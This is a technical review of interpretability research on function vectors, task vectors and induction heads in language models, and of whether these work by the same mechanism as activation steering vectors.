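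To measure induction scores, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head scores high if, during the repetition, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. The function-vector score is Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect, averaged over tasks. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15%. The groups are still related, since in most models the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score.

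They then disabled up to 20% of a model's heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over many tasks, so it no longer carried information about the current task. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads.

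Some of that damage might come from induction heads that also work as function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it considerably. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model both groups mattered about equally.

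Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, except in the smaller models. Both findings can be right, because predicting a long text and learning a task from ten examples are different abilities.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much they help the model answer demonstrated tasks, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing guards against overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage.

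Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints for each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and grew stronger until training ended. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

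Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction may help a head learn the more effective mechanism, after which the head gives induction up. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because they now do several things. If so, function-vector heads with no induction behaviour should matter less, but removing only those heads still lowered accuracy a lot. They suggest testing this more directly by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

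### Small models trained from scratch

A language model's training text contains so many tasks that nobody can say exactly which ones the model has learned. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers only on artificial tasks. In their main type of task, each prompt has its own hidden weights $w$, each demonstration is a pair $(x,\,w\cdot x)$, and the model must predict the output for a new $x$. The six entries of $w$ fully describe each prompt's task.

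A three-layer model learned to do this from prompts with up to 63 demonstrations. Yang and colleagues then copied an activation from such a prompt into a prompt without demonstrations, much as Hendel and colleagues had done. With the copied activation, the model's mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. The model had therefore formed a task vector although its training did not require one, but the vector worked less well than the demonstrations.

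The vector emerged clearly only when Yang and colleagues put a special token at the front of the prompt, as a place to insert the vector, and left nothing between each input and its output. With a separator there, like the arrow in "hot → cold", they found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that a large language model uses the arrow's meaning as an anchor for summarising the task, while for a small model with a fixed prompt format the separator is only a placeholder.

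The task vector was less distinct in deeper models, which spread the information about $w$ over several layers. With eight layers, the extracted vector was hardly better than guessing. The vector was clearest at about the point where further demonstrations stopped helping, and it became more diffuse after that. Something similar could explain some of the failures in Da Silva and colleagues' tests, though their models are very different.

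To get a stronger vector, Yang and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i}\Big[\underbrace{\ell\big(M(P_i),\,f(x_{i+1})\big)}_{\text{with demonstrations}}+\underbrace{\ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\tau_i),\,f(x_{\text{test}})\big)}_{\text{with the vector alone}}\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the task, $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ demonstrations and a query, and $\tau_i$ is the activation at a chosen layer after those demonstrations. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises wrong answers when $\tau_i$ is inserted into a prompt that contains only a test input, so the model learns to store the task at that layer. Researchers then don't have to search for the best layer.

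With this loss, eight-layer models did almost as well with the vector as with demonstrations, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. Their ordinary in-context learning stayed about as good as before, and they did better on some unfamiliar prompts. When the task changed partway through the prompt, they adapted much better than models trained in the usual way, but they improved less on unfamiliar regression problems. Yang and colleagues showed similar benefits on two artificial languages, but all their models were far smaller than GPT-J.

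### The vector as a single demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose a theory of what a task vector can't do. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single demonstration, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the real ones.

Their argument concerns linear transformers, a simplified kind without MLPs and without the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a single layer of this kind can learn to predict, up to a constant factor,

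$$\hat y=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i^{\top}\Big)q$$

where $(x_i,y_i)$ are the demonstrations and $q$ is the query. The matrix in brackets is the model's estimate of the mapping from inputs to outputs, and every demonstration contributes its own term. A task vector instead merges the demonstrations first, into $x_v=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$ and $y_v=\sum_i\beta_i y_i$, where the $\beta_i$ are weights. The prediction becomes

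$$\hat y=y_v\,(x_v\cdot q)$$

Since $x_v\cdot q$ is a number, every answer is a multiple of the same vector $y_v$. A matrix with this property has rank one.

For a two-dimensional example, let "big" be $(1,0)$ and "small" be $(-1,0)$, and let the merged demonstration be "big → small". For the query "big", the prediction is $(-1,0)\times 1=(-1,0)$, which is "small". For the query "small", it is $(-1,0)\times(-1)=(1,0)$, which is "big". The one demonstration works for both queries because the two words' vectors are exact opposites.

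Now let "a" be $(1,0)$ and "A" be $(0,1)$, and suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter. With two separate demonstrations, "a → A" and "A → a", the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the two entries and gives the right answer both times. If we merge the demonstrations with weights of one half, $x_v$ and $y_v$ are both $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The prediction is then $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ for either query, halfway between "a" and "A". Different weights don't help, because both answers still point in the same direction. Dong and colleagues prove the general result that a rank-one matrix can map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y=x$ or $y=-x$.

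They tested this on LLaMA 7B with tasks that mix both directions of a mapping, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table shows accuracy.

| Task | Vector, first direction only | Vector, reverse direction only | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
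| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying a letter | n/a | n/a | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | n/a | n/a | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Letter case is the clearest example. LLaMA handles the mixed task perfectly from demonstrations, but with the vector it gives the right letter in the right case only about half the time, as expected from the calculation with "a" and "A"; the errors are in the case, not the letter. The translation result is weaker evidence because the model struggled with mixed translation even with demonstrations.

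Dong and colleagues see copying and antonyms as the two exceptions that their proof allows, $y=x$ and $y=-x$, but the proof covers only a single pair of vectors. If "hot" is $(0,1)$, the merged demonstration "big → small" gives $(-1,0)\times 0$, the zero vector, which is no answer. A rank-one matrix also can't copy 26 different letters or name the capitals of both France and Italy, because all its outputs lie along one direction. Task vectors in real models do all these things, so the later layers must contribute much that the linear theory leaves out, such as facts stored in their MLPs. The experiment shows a weakness of task vectors, but rank may not be its cause.

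Other evidence is mixed on whether the vector behaves like one demonstration. On factual tasks, LLaMA 13B scored 68.8% with the vector alone and 69.5% with one real demonstration. But on grammar tasks, it scored 85.2% with the vector and only 56.2% with one demonstration. The vector could still be acting like a single, unusually good demonstration, because it combines ten.

The theory also suggests inserting more than one vector. Dong and colleagues put a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt with several demonstrations. With four demonstrations, average accuracy was 81.5% without vectors, 84.7% with a vector at only the last arrow, and 85.6% with one at every arrow. On tasks that run in both directions, the corresponding figures were 67.2%, 70.4%, and 72.5%. The extra vectors help consistently, but most of the difficulty with two-way tasks remains.

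### Several tasks in one prompt

A two-way task mixes two rules, but each query has one right answer. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) mixes rules that all apply to the same query, so each query has several right answers. One of its prompts contains 80 sums in random order, 20 with the answer in digits and 20 each with the answer in English, French and Spanish, and ends with "91 + 83 →". The model can write only one answer, but its probabilities for the next words show which answers it could have given.

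They tested four such mixtures on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B. In every case, at least two tasks typically received a substantial share of the probability, but the shares didn't match the equal numbers of demonstrations. Llama 3 gave more probability to digits, Qwen gave more to English words, and GPT-3.5 gave much more to naming the capital than to naming the continent or capitalising the country. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

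A model can divide its probability between the answers to different tasks even if it was never trained on prompts that mix tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on eight tasks, with only one task in each prompt. Each task was to return the character at a certain position in a string. They then gave the model prompts that mixed demonstrations for the second and sixth positions. When half the demonstrations were for each task, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%, and the probabilities moved with the proportions. They also prove that a seven-layer transformer could run several tasks in parallel and weight them by their demonstrations, but they don't prove that training produces such a model.

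Weighted averages of Hendel and colleagues' task vectors can reproduce the effect. A single vector can therefore encode more than one task, and the model's output is then a compromise between them.

### What each demonstration contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took a function vector apart into contributions from individual demonstrations. Todd and colleagues had averaged over many prompts, which hides those contributions, so Wang and colleagues computed a separate function vector for each prompt. They then ran the same prompt again while letting the last token attend only to the $i$th demonstration and the query, which gave a partial vector $v_i$. Finally, they looked for weights $w_i$ such that

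$$v_{\text{FV}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

They fitted one weight for each position and used the same weights for a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real function vector was at least 0.925. Adding the sum to zero-shot prompts restored most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

Part of this follows from how attention works, since a head's output is already a weighted average over token positions. It is more surprising that one fixed set of weights works for all the selected heads together, because different heads weight the demonstrations differently and the weights could vary from prompt to prompt.

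Demonstrations can also affect one another, because the model reads each one in light of those before it. To study the effect of this, Wang and colleagues used prompts in which some demonstrations are ambiguous. For instance, "put → put" could show either the past tense or copying, while "go → went" can only show the past tense. In one test, three of ten demonstrations were unambiguous, and the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of the attention they paid to demonstrations. Blocking attention between demonstrations reduced this to 32%, barely more than an equal share of 30%.

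Wang and colleagues also separated where the heads attend from what they copy. They recorded the attention patterns and the copied information in both the intact model and the blocked one, then combined them in all four ways. Better attention patterns improved the function vector fairly consistently, while changes in the copied information sometimes improved it and sometimes made it worse.

Wang and colleagues replaced either the query or the demonstrations to see which determines where the heads attend. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations changed which ones the heads attended to most, while replacing the query mainly changed how much attention they all received. This differs from the linear theory, in which a demonstration matters more if its input resembles the query. For capitalisation, though, the query mattered more.

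The decomposition suggests another explanation for the failure on letter case. In a prompt that mixes "a → A" with "B → b", the function vector would be a sum of two rules, like the mixtures that Xiong and colleagues studied. Later layers would receive both rules without any information about which one applies to the query. Copying and antonyms would not have this problem because the same rule works in both directions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They limit their claims to simple word tasks and to how the vector forms, and leave open how later layers use it.

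### Relations in images, and the scope of "not"

Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks on single words. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, looked for function vectors in models that process images. The model sees a picture with several objects and has to name the one that is, for example, above a given object. Four earlier pictures demonstrate the relation. In the control prompts, each of the four shows a different relation, so they don't favour any one relation.

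Fu and colleagues followed Todd and colleagues' procedure but selected the ten best heads separately for each relation. Adding the resulting vectors improved accuracy on prompts without demonstrations in both OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Training the vectors further, with the models' weights frozen, raised accuracy well above that of ordinary in-context learning. That baseline was easy to beat, because the models scored just 9.7% and 26.8% on artificial pictures with four demonstrations, and the training used many more examples than that. Fu and colleagues also added vectors together to solve analogies with relations for which they had not extracted a vector, such as "above left". Such combinations are simpler than Todd and colleagues' composed tasks, because whether an object is above another doesn't depend on whether it is to the left.

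Yanaka and Yamamoto tested negation in GPT-J and Qwen3 4B by asking for either the negating word in a review sentence or the part of the sentence that it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the affected part is "call customer service often". They scored only sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations. Function vectors and task vectors restored about 80 to 90% of correct answers for the negating word, but no more than about 50% for the affected part, and sometimes none.

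Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the vectors may not work well for answers of several words. That can't be the only reason, because the vectors also did badly when the model had to give only the last word of the part of the sentence that the negation affects. Yanaka and Yamamoto also suggest that the models handle the scope of negation poorly even without the vectors. When given demonstrations, GPT-J found the last word in 24.5% of sentences, while a simple baseline found it in 56.9%.

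Task vectors did better than function vectors on this harder task, particularly in later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing the last token's state, unlike adding to it, can erase errors from earlier layers.

### Finding the heads faster

Todd and colleagues' selection method needs a separate run for every head on every prompt, or about 200,000 runs for GPT-J. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient-based method that works backwards from the model's output to estimate how much each component contributed. In their tests, which used function vectors from written instructions, this was much faster and gave more accurate vectors. Accuracy rose further when they distributed the intervention across the model instead of summing everything into one vector.

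*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also reports that injecting each head's output separately worked better than injecting a single summed vector in Gemma 2 2B, with average scores of 0.570 and 0.442 respectively. Todd and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on most tasks, so the benefit may depend on the model.

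The same paper selects heads by how far their output on a task departs from a baseline. When the baseline was not subtracted, the method chose heads whose outputs are large for reasons unrelated to the task, and the vector for capitals failed completely at every strength. Jorgensen and colleagues had addressed the same problem for whole activations by mean-centring.

Two other papers from 2026 question whether the selected heads all have the same function. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* separates heads that support the answer from heads that suppress it, so ranking heads by absolute effect could put opposing heads into the same sum. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function-vector heads with heads that represent a concept similarly across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two kinds were in similar layers, but almost no heads were in the top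 20 for both. The heads that cause the right answer are therefore usually not the ones that represent the concept independently of format.

### What steering researchers could take from this

The finding on ambiguous demonstrations can be applied to steering. Contrastive activation addition weights all prompt pairs equally, even those that differ in more than the intended behaviour. If an honest answer is also longer than the dishonest one, the pair could represent either honesty or length. Dropping such pairs or giving them less weight would imitate how the model treats ambiguous demonstrations. It might also make the activation differences more consistent across pairs, which Braun and colleagues found is associated with more reliable steering.

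The problem with two-way tasks affects any behaviour that should depend on the input. For example, a developer may want a model to refuse harmful requests more often and harmless ones less often. A single vector that pushes every prompt the same way can't do that unless later layers respond to it differently for the two kinds of request, which would be worth testing before relying on one vector. Yang and colleagues' training loss could give developers a fixed place in the model for such interventions, but only if it works at a much larger scale.

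There is little sign that steering researchers have used any of these results. Most of the documented connections are references to steering in function-vector papers. Fu and colleagues cite activation addition and mean-centring as background to their function vectors, and Pham and colleagues describe function vectors as a means of steering, but Yin and Steinhardt cite no steering papers. The most practical connection is in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), which trains task vectors instead of extracting them from activations. Besides the usual functional tasks, it includes questions that each offer a short-sighted and a far-sighted choice, which is close to the myopia that Panickssery and colleagues had steered in Llama 2.

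## Whether function vectors and steering vectors work by the same mechanism

Steering researchers can rely on findings about function vectors only if steering vectors work in a similar way. Both kinds of vector can be computed with similar arithmetic, such as a difference in means, and can have similar effects on the output. These similarities don't establish that the effects have the same cause inside the model. The same later components would also have to respond to both vectors in the same way.

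In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun and colleagues' steering vectors pointed in different directions depending on the type of prompt. Their success was still correlated over 36 sets of questions, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Comparing the directions alone would not have revealed this correlation. The different directions are a reason not to infer the mechanism behind a vector from its effect.

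### Function vectors from instructions

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from demonstrations, while many steering vectors come from instructions or contrasting statements. Zou and colleagues' honesty vector, for example, comes from instructions to be honest or dishonest. Any difference between the two kinds of vector might therefore be due to the form of the prompt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by presenting the same tasks in both forms. To get the capital of Egypt, they either gave the model other countries with their capitals or told it "Map a country to its capital city".

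They had a large Llama model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. As controls, they replaced shuffled-label prompts with three kinds of text that don't reveal the task: token sequences about as probable as a real instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They then followed Todd and colleagues' procedure, using the 20 most influential heads.

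Adding the resulting vectors to zero-shot prompts raised average accuracy over about 50 tasks from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models, which have been taught to follow instructions, than in base models, which have only learned to predict text.

However, the top heads for the two forms of prompt were mostly different. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B, and post-training didn't change either number. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average, and an overlap of four is about ten times what chance would give.

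A cut-off at 20 can exaggerate such a difference, because a head that ranks 15th for demonstrations and 25th for instructions counts as unshared. In another test, which depends less on the cut-off, Davidson and colleagues selected heads with one form of prompt, recorded their outputs with the other form, and built vectors from those outputs. These mixed vectors always did worse than the ordinary ones. In most cases, though, heads selected with instructions worked better on demonstrations than heads selected with demonstrations did on instructions. The instruction heads evidently play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and the demonstration heads play a smaller part in following instructions.

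Adding both vectors together usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well. So part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. In three base models, the vectors raised accuracy nearly to the level they gave in the post-trained versions, although the Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing. A base model can apparently use a vector that it is bad at producing. The comparison of heads therefore only concerns how a model forms a task vector, which is a separate question from how it uses one.

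Davidson and colleagues tested the same simple tasks as Todd and colleagues. They also acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common task representation doesn't prove that none exists.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a changed prior

A proposal for a common explanation came later in 2025 from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as if it had to decide between a concept $c$, such as answering in the manner of a psychopath, and its opposite $c'$. By the model's "belief" in $c$ they mean the probability $p(c\mid x)$ given the prompt $x$. Bayes' rule splits the logarithm of the odds into two parts:

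$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}}_{\text{evidence}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}}_{\text{prior}}$$

In their account, demonstrations add evidence, while steering changes the prior. Earlier research had found that each additional demonstration counts for less, so in their model the evidence grows as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than in proportion to the number of demonstrations $N$. Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which additional demonstrations lose value, not the steering strength as in earlier sections.

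The steering part follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a linear classifier can read the log-odds of $c$ from the activation $h$ as $w\cdot h+k$. Adding a direction $d$ with strength $m$ then changes the log-odds by $m\,(w\cdot d)$, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Writing $a$ for $w\cdot d$ and $b$ for the prior log-odds gives the full model:

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p(c\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log o}}$$

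As an invented example, let $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so that the evidence is $\sqrt N$. With 16 demonstrations and no steering, the log-odds are $-6+4=-2$, a probability of about 12%. Steering with $m=1$ adds 2, so the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. The table gives the probability of the behaviour for other combinations.

| Demonstrations | $m=-1$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
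| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% |
| 36 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The same vector adds less than two percentage points with no demonstrations and 38 points with 16. Someone who tested it only on the bare question would conclude that it hardly works. The number of demonstrations needed to reach 50% also follows from the formula:

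$$N^*=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example this is 36 without steering, 16 with $m=1$ and 64 with $m=-1$.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked Llama whether it would say various statements, after giving it up to 128 earlier questions answered in character as demonstrations. The five characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For steering they used contrastive activation addition. They fitted the four parameters with some steering strengths left out, then predicted Llama's behaviour at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five characters. For $N^*$, the point at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not, it was 0.97. They report similar results for a classification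 task with swapped labels, which is closer to the functional tasks of in-context-learning research.

A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probabilities rise smoothly with both $N$ and $m$, and many formulas with four adjustable parameters would fit such a pattern fairly well. Predicting $N^*$ is a harder test, because $N^*$ depends on where the curve crosses 50% and not only on its general shape. The fit holds only within a limited range of strengths, beyond which steering stops having a regular effect. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

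The experiment rules out the simple explanation that the persona vectors merely raise the score of "Yes". The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only did this would help on one half and hurt on the other, and the average would hardly change. The effect of the persona vectors must therefore depend on the statement, as a function vector's effect depends on the query.

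A more serious problem is that the formula gives every prompt the same shift in log-odds. Braun and colleagues found that steering often moves individual examples in the wrong direction, which a constant shift can't do. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages over many questions and note that it fits averages better than the raw data. The formula may therefore describe the average effect of steering well but not its effect on a particular prompt.

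The account could cover function vectors too. If $c$ is the task of giving opposites, a function vector would make that task more probable, and the model would still have to work out the opposite of each word. This would also fit Xiong, Cai and colleagues' finding that models divide their probability between several demonstrated tasks. But Bigelow and colleagues tested only contrastive vectors, and one of their results fits less well with a shared internal route. When scaled to the same length, steering vectors computed from prompts with several demonstrations worked less well than vectors from single questions. If demonstrations moved the activations in the direction that steering uses, more demonstrations should give a better vector, or at least not a worse one.

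### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Researchers can use the logit lens to look inside the model as well as at its answers. Todd and colleagues had found that the words a function vector decodes to don't account for its effect. In April 2026, Nadaf, an independent researcher, asked whether the lens can find the right answer in the model's own activations on tasks where steering works. Nadaf's function vectors are differences in means, like many steering vectors. There are 72 combinations of the 12 tasks with the base and instruction-tuned versions of the three models.

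Nadaf expected to find cases in which the answer was readable but steering failed. The reverse was more common:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Steering therefore worked without a readable answer in 10 of the 68 combinations where it worked. Both thresholds were low. Steering counted as working if it succeeded on more than 10% of queries, and the answer counted as readable if the right token was among the lens's top ten at some layer on more than 10% of queries. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1, steering succeeded on 88% of queries, but the right token was in the lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of them at any layer.

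The ten cases are probably not all genuine. One is the task of naming a thing's category, on which the base Llama model averaged only 8.5% accuracy with steering, below the threshold. More importantly, the lens results in the table come from the model *without* the vector. They show that the unsteered model had no readable answer, not that the vector produces an answer by an unreadable route. Steered answers were also scored more loosely, since they could come a few tokens late, and this alone can create a gap.

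Nadaf tested whether the answer was present in a form that the lens can't read. Correcting the scale and offset of each layer's activations before applying the lens made little difference. A small neural network trained to find the answer did better, recovering it in five of the ten cases. In Gemma's instruction-tuned version, for example, the network ranked the first letter of a word in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the lens.

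That leaves five cases in which no method found the answer, but three of them concern the colours of objects. That task has only about eight colours, so a network can do very well with ten guesses without using the object. A control network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well as the real one. The test therefore can't detect colour information, and its failure to find any is little evidence that the information is absent.

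Differences between model families are more relevant to the question of mechanism. Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs in all three families. In Mistral's instruction-tuned version, the vector for object colours raised the share of queries with a readable answer from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the lens still found almost no readable answers on the tasks where it had failed before, even when steering succeeded. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write information about the answer into the residual stream, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process it.

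The scoring problem also affects this comparison, since a steered model that writes "the" before its answer would leave no trace either. The division between model families isn't clean, because the capitals vector barely changed what the lens could read in Mistral's instruction-tuned version. But if Nadaf is even partly right, vectors made the same way can work by different mechanisms in different models. Differences in mechanism might then not match the distinction between function vectors and steering vectors.

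### Changing a value or pushing the answer

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether steering changes a value that the model goes on to use or only its answer. The idea is that if the value has changed, later calculations should use the new one. Suppose a model keeping a running total has written "7", and someone changes the total inside the model to 4. If the next instruction is to add 2, the model should continue with 6, and if the instruction is to add 5, it should continue with 9. An intervention that only pushes the model towards writing "6" would give the right result in the first case but not in the second.

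They began with a case where they knew the right continuation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, so the model can't get it by counting them. They then flipped this bit in the model's activations without changing the written text. In two versions of the task with different rules, the model's next bit followed from the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they kept the altered state and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They therefore describe the edited part of the activations as a register, a place where the model stores a value for later use.

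Next they built a function vector for flipping the bit in the first version of the task. Since vectors from demonstrations transferred poorly, they averaged the outputs of five attention heads on the model's own written traces for each bit value, then subtracted one average from the other. This vector produced the desired next bit in 64.3% of cases, compared with 80% from editing the register. Although the two interventions had similar effects on the output, the function vector's change to the activations was about twice as large, and at most 13.4% of that change's squared length lay in the directions that make up the register.

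Ordinary word tasks have no known register, so Shih and colleagues tested the weaker idea that a function vector recreates the state the model has when it performs the task. If it does, copying the real state from a prompt with correct demonstrations into a run on a shuffled-label prompt should work. The function vector should also work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' states. They tested both predictions on past-tense formation in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama 3.1 8B, using shuffled-label prompts with ten demonstrations.

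For each of 64 prompts, they measured how much an intervention raised the right answer's log-probability relative to a wrong one's. An effect of 1 in the table equals the improvement from copying in the real state at the last token after every remaining layer.

| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Real state copied in at every remaining layer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
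| Real state copied in at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Average difference between the real states, at the function vector's size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Neither prediction held. The full-size vectors worked, but they were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. This is partly because Shih and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 15 and 10 to get a strong effect, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs unscaled.

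The failure at one layer seems to contradict Hendel and colleagues, who copied in a state at a single layer and kept most of the in-context accuracy. Two differences may explain it. Hendel and colleagues' prompts contained no demonstrations, while Shih and colleagues' prompts contained shuffled ones, which heads in later layers could still read. The choice of layer probably matters even more. Shih and colleagues intervened after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but all the heads that supplied the function vectors are in later layers, so the natural state at the point of intervention can't contain their output. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might still resemble a state the model normally reaches several layers later, which their test doesn't rule out.

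The table also compares the function vector with a difference in means, as used in contrastive activation addition. Here, that is the average difference between the states on correct and shuffled prompts. In Llama, the difference in means had almost no effect at a size where the function vector worked very well. In Qwen, it worked slightly better than the function vector, but so did the vector for a different task. The past-tense result in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that the vector conveys the past tense in particular. Perhaps any large and somewhat structured vector there disrupts the influence of the shuffled demonstrations, which would help the right answer.

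Shih and colleagues also added a function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen, or somewhere between layers 18 and 25 of 32 in Llama. If the model quickly turned the vector into a stored task, subtracting it earlier should do no harm, so they conclude that there is no sign of an early, self-sustaining task state. The result is also what one would expect if many middle layers keep using the vector while it remains in the residual stream. That would agree with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors stop working when added about two thirds of the way through the model.

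### The case for one mechanism

Once someone has added a vector to the residual stream, later layers receive only the sum, which doesn't show how the vector was found. If a difference in means and a sum of head outputs happened to be the same vector, they would have the same effect. The two literatures differ in how researchers find vectors, so this difference need not correspond to any difference inside the model.

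The best reply to this argument is that it applies to any vector, including a random one. Later layers can respond to different directions through entirely different components, so a shared residual stream makes a common mechanism possible but doesn't show that there is one.

Davidson and colleagues' results on base models strengthen the argument. Post-training helps a model form a task vector from an instruction, but some base models can already use such a vector once it has been formed. This suggests that the mechanism for using task vectors is more general than any one way of producing them, and vectors for honesty or refusal might use it too. However, the study only tested vectors for functional tasks. It supports a shared mechanism for using vectors from instructions and demonstrations, but doesn't show that vectors for steering behaviour use it.

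The Bayesian account does include behaviour, and it puts demonstrations and steering into one formula that predicts average results well. One can object, however, that many mechanisms could add log-odds, so two effects that add in this way need not share a mechanism. For the formula to support a single mechanism, what Bigelow and colleagues call belief would have to correspond to something specific in the activations that both demonstrations and steering change. Their finding that steering works only at one or a few layers suggests where to look for it.

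Another possible version of the one-mechanism view is that function vectors don't carry a task in any interesting sense and change the output only by pushing the model far from its normal state, as a strong steering vector does. This fits the Qwen results well but not the Llama results, where other vectors of the same size had little effect or did harm. Todd and colleagues' vectors also worked without a multiplier and gave a different correct answer for each query, which is hard to explain as the effect of a crude push.

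### The case for two mechanisms

Functional and behavioural tasks seem to require different things of a vector. An antonym vector has to produce a different answer for each word, whereas a politeness vector could in principle just make polite words more likely, whatever the input. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors did better on functional tasks and in-context vectors did better on behavioural ones, as this difference would lead one to expect.

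But the contrast is weaker than it looks. The persona vectors in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment also had to make the model answer "Yes" to some statements and "No" to others, so a behavioural vector can have effects that depend on the input. And Brumley and colleagues compared whole methods, so their result can't be attributed to the vectors alone.

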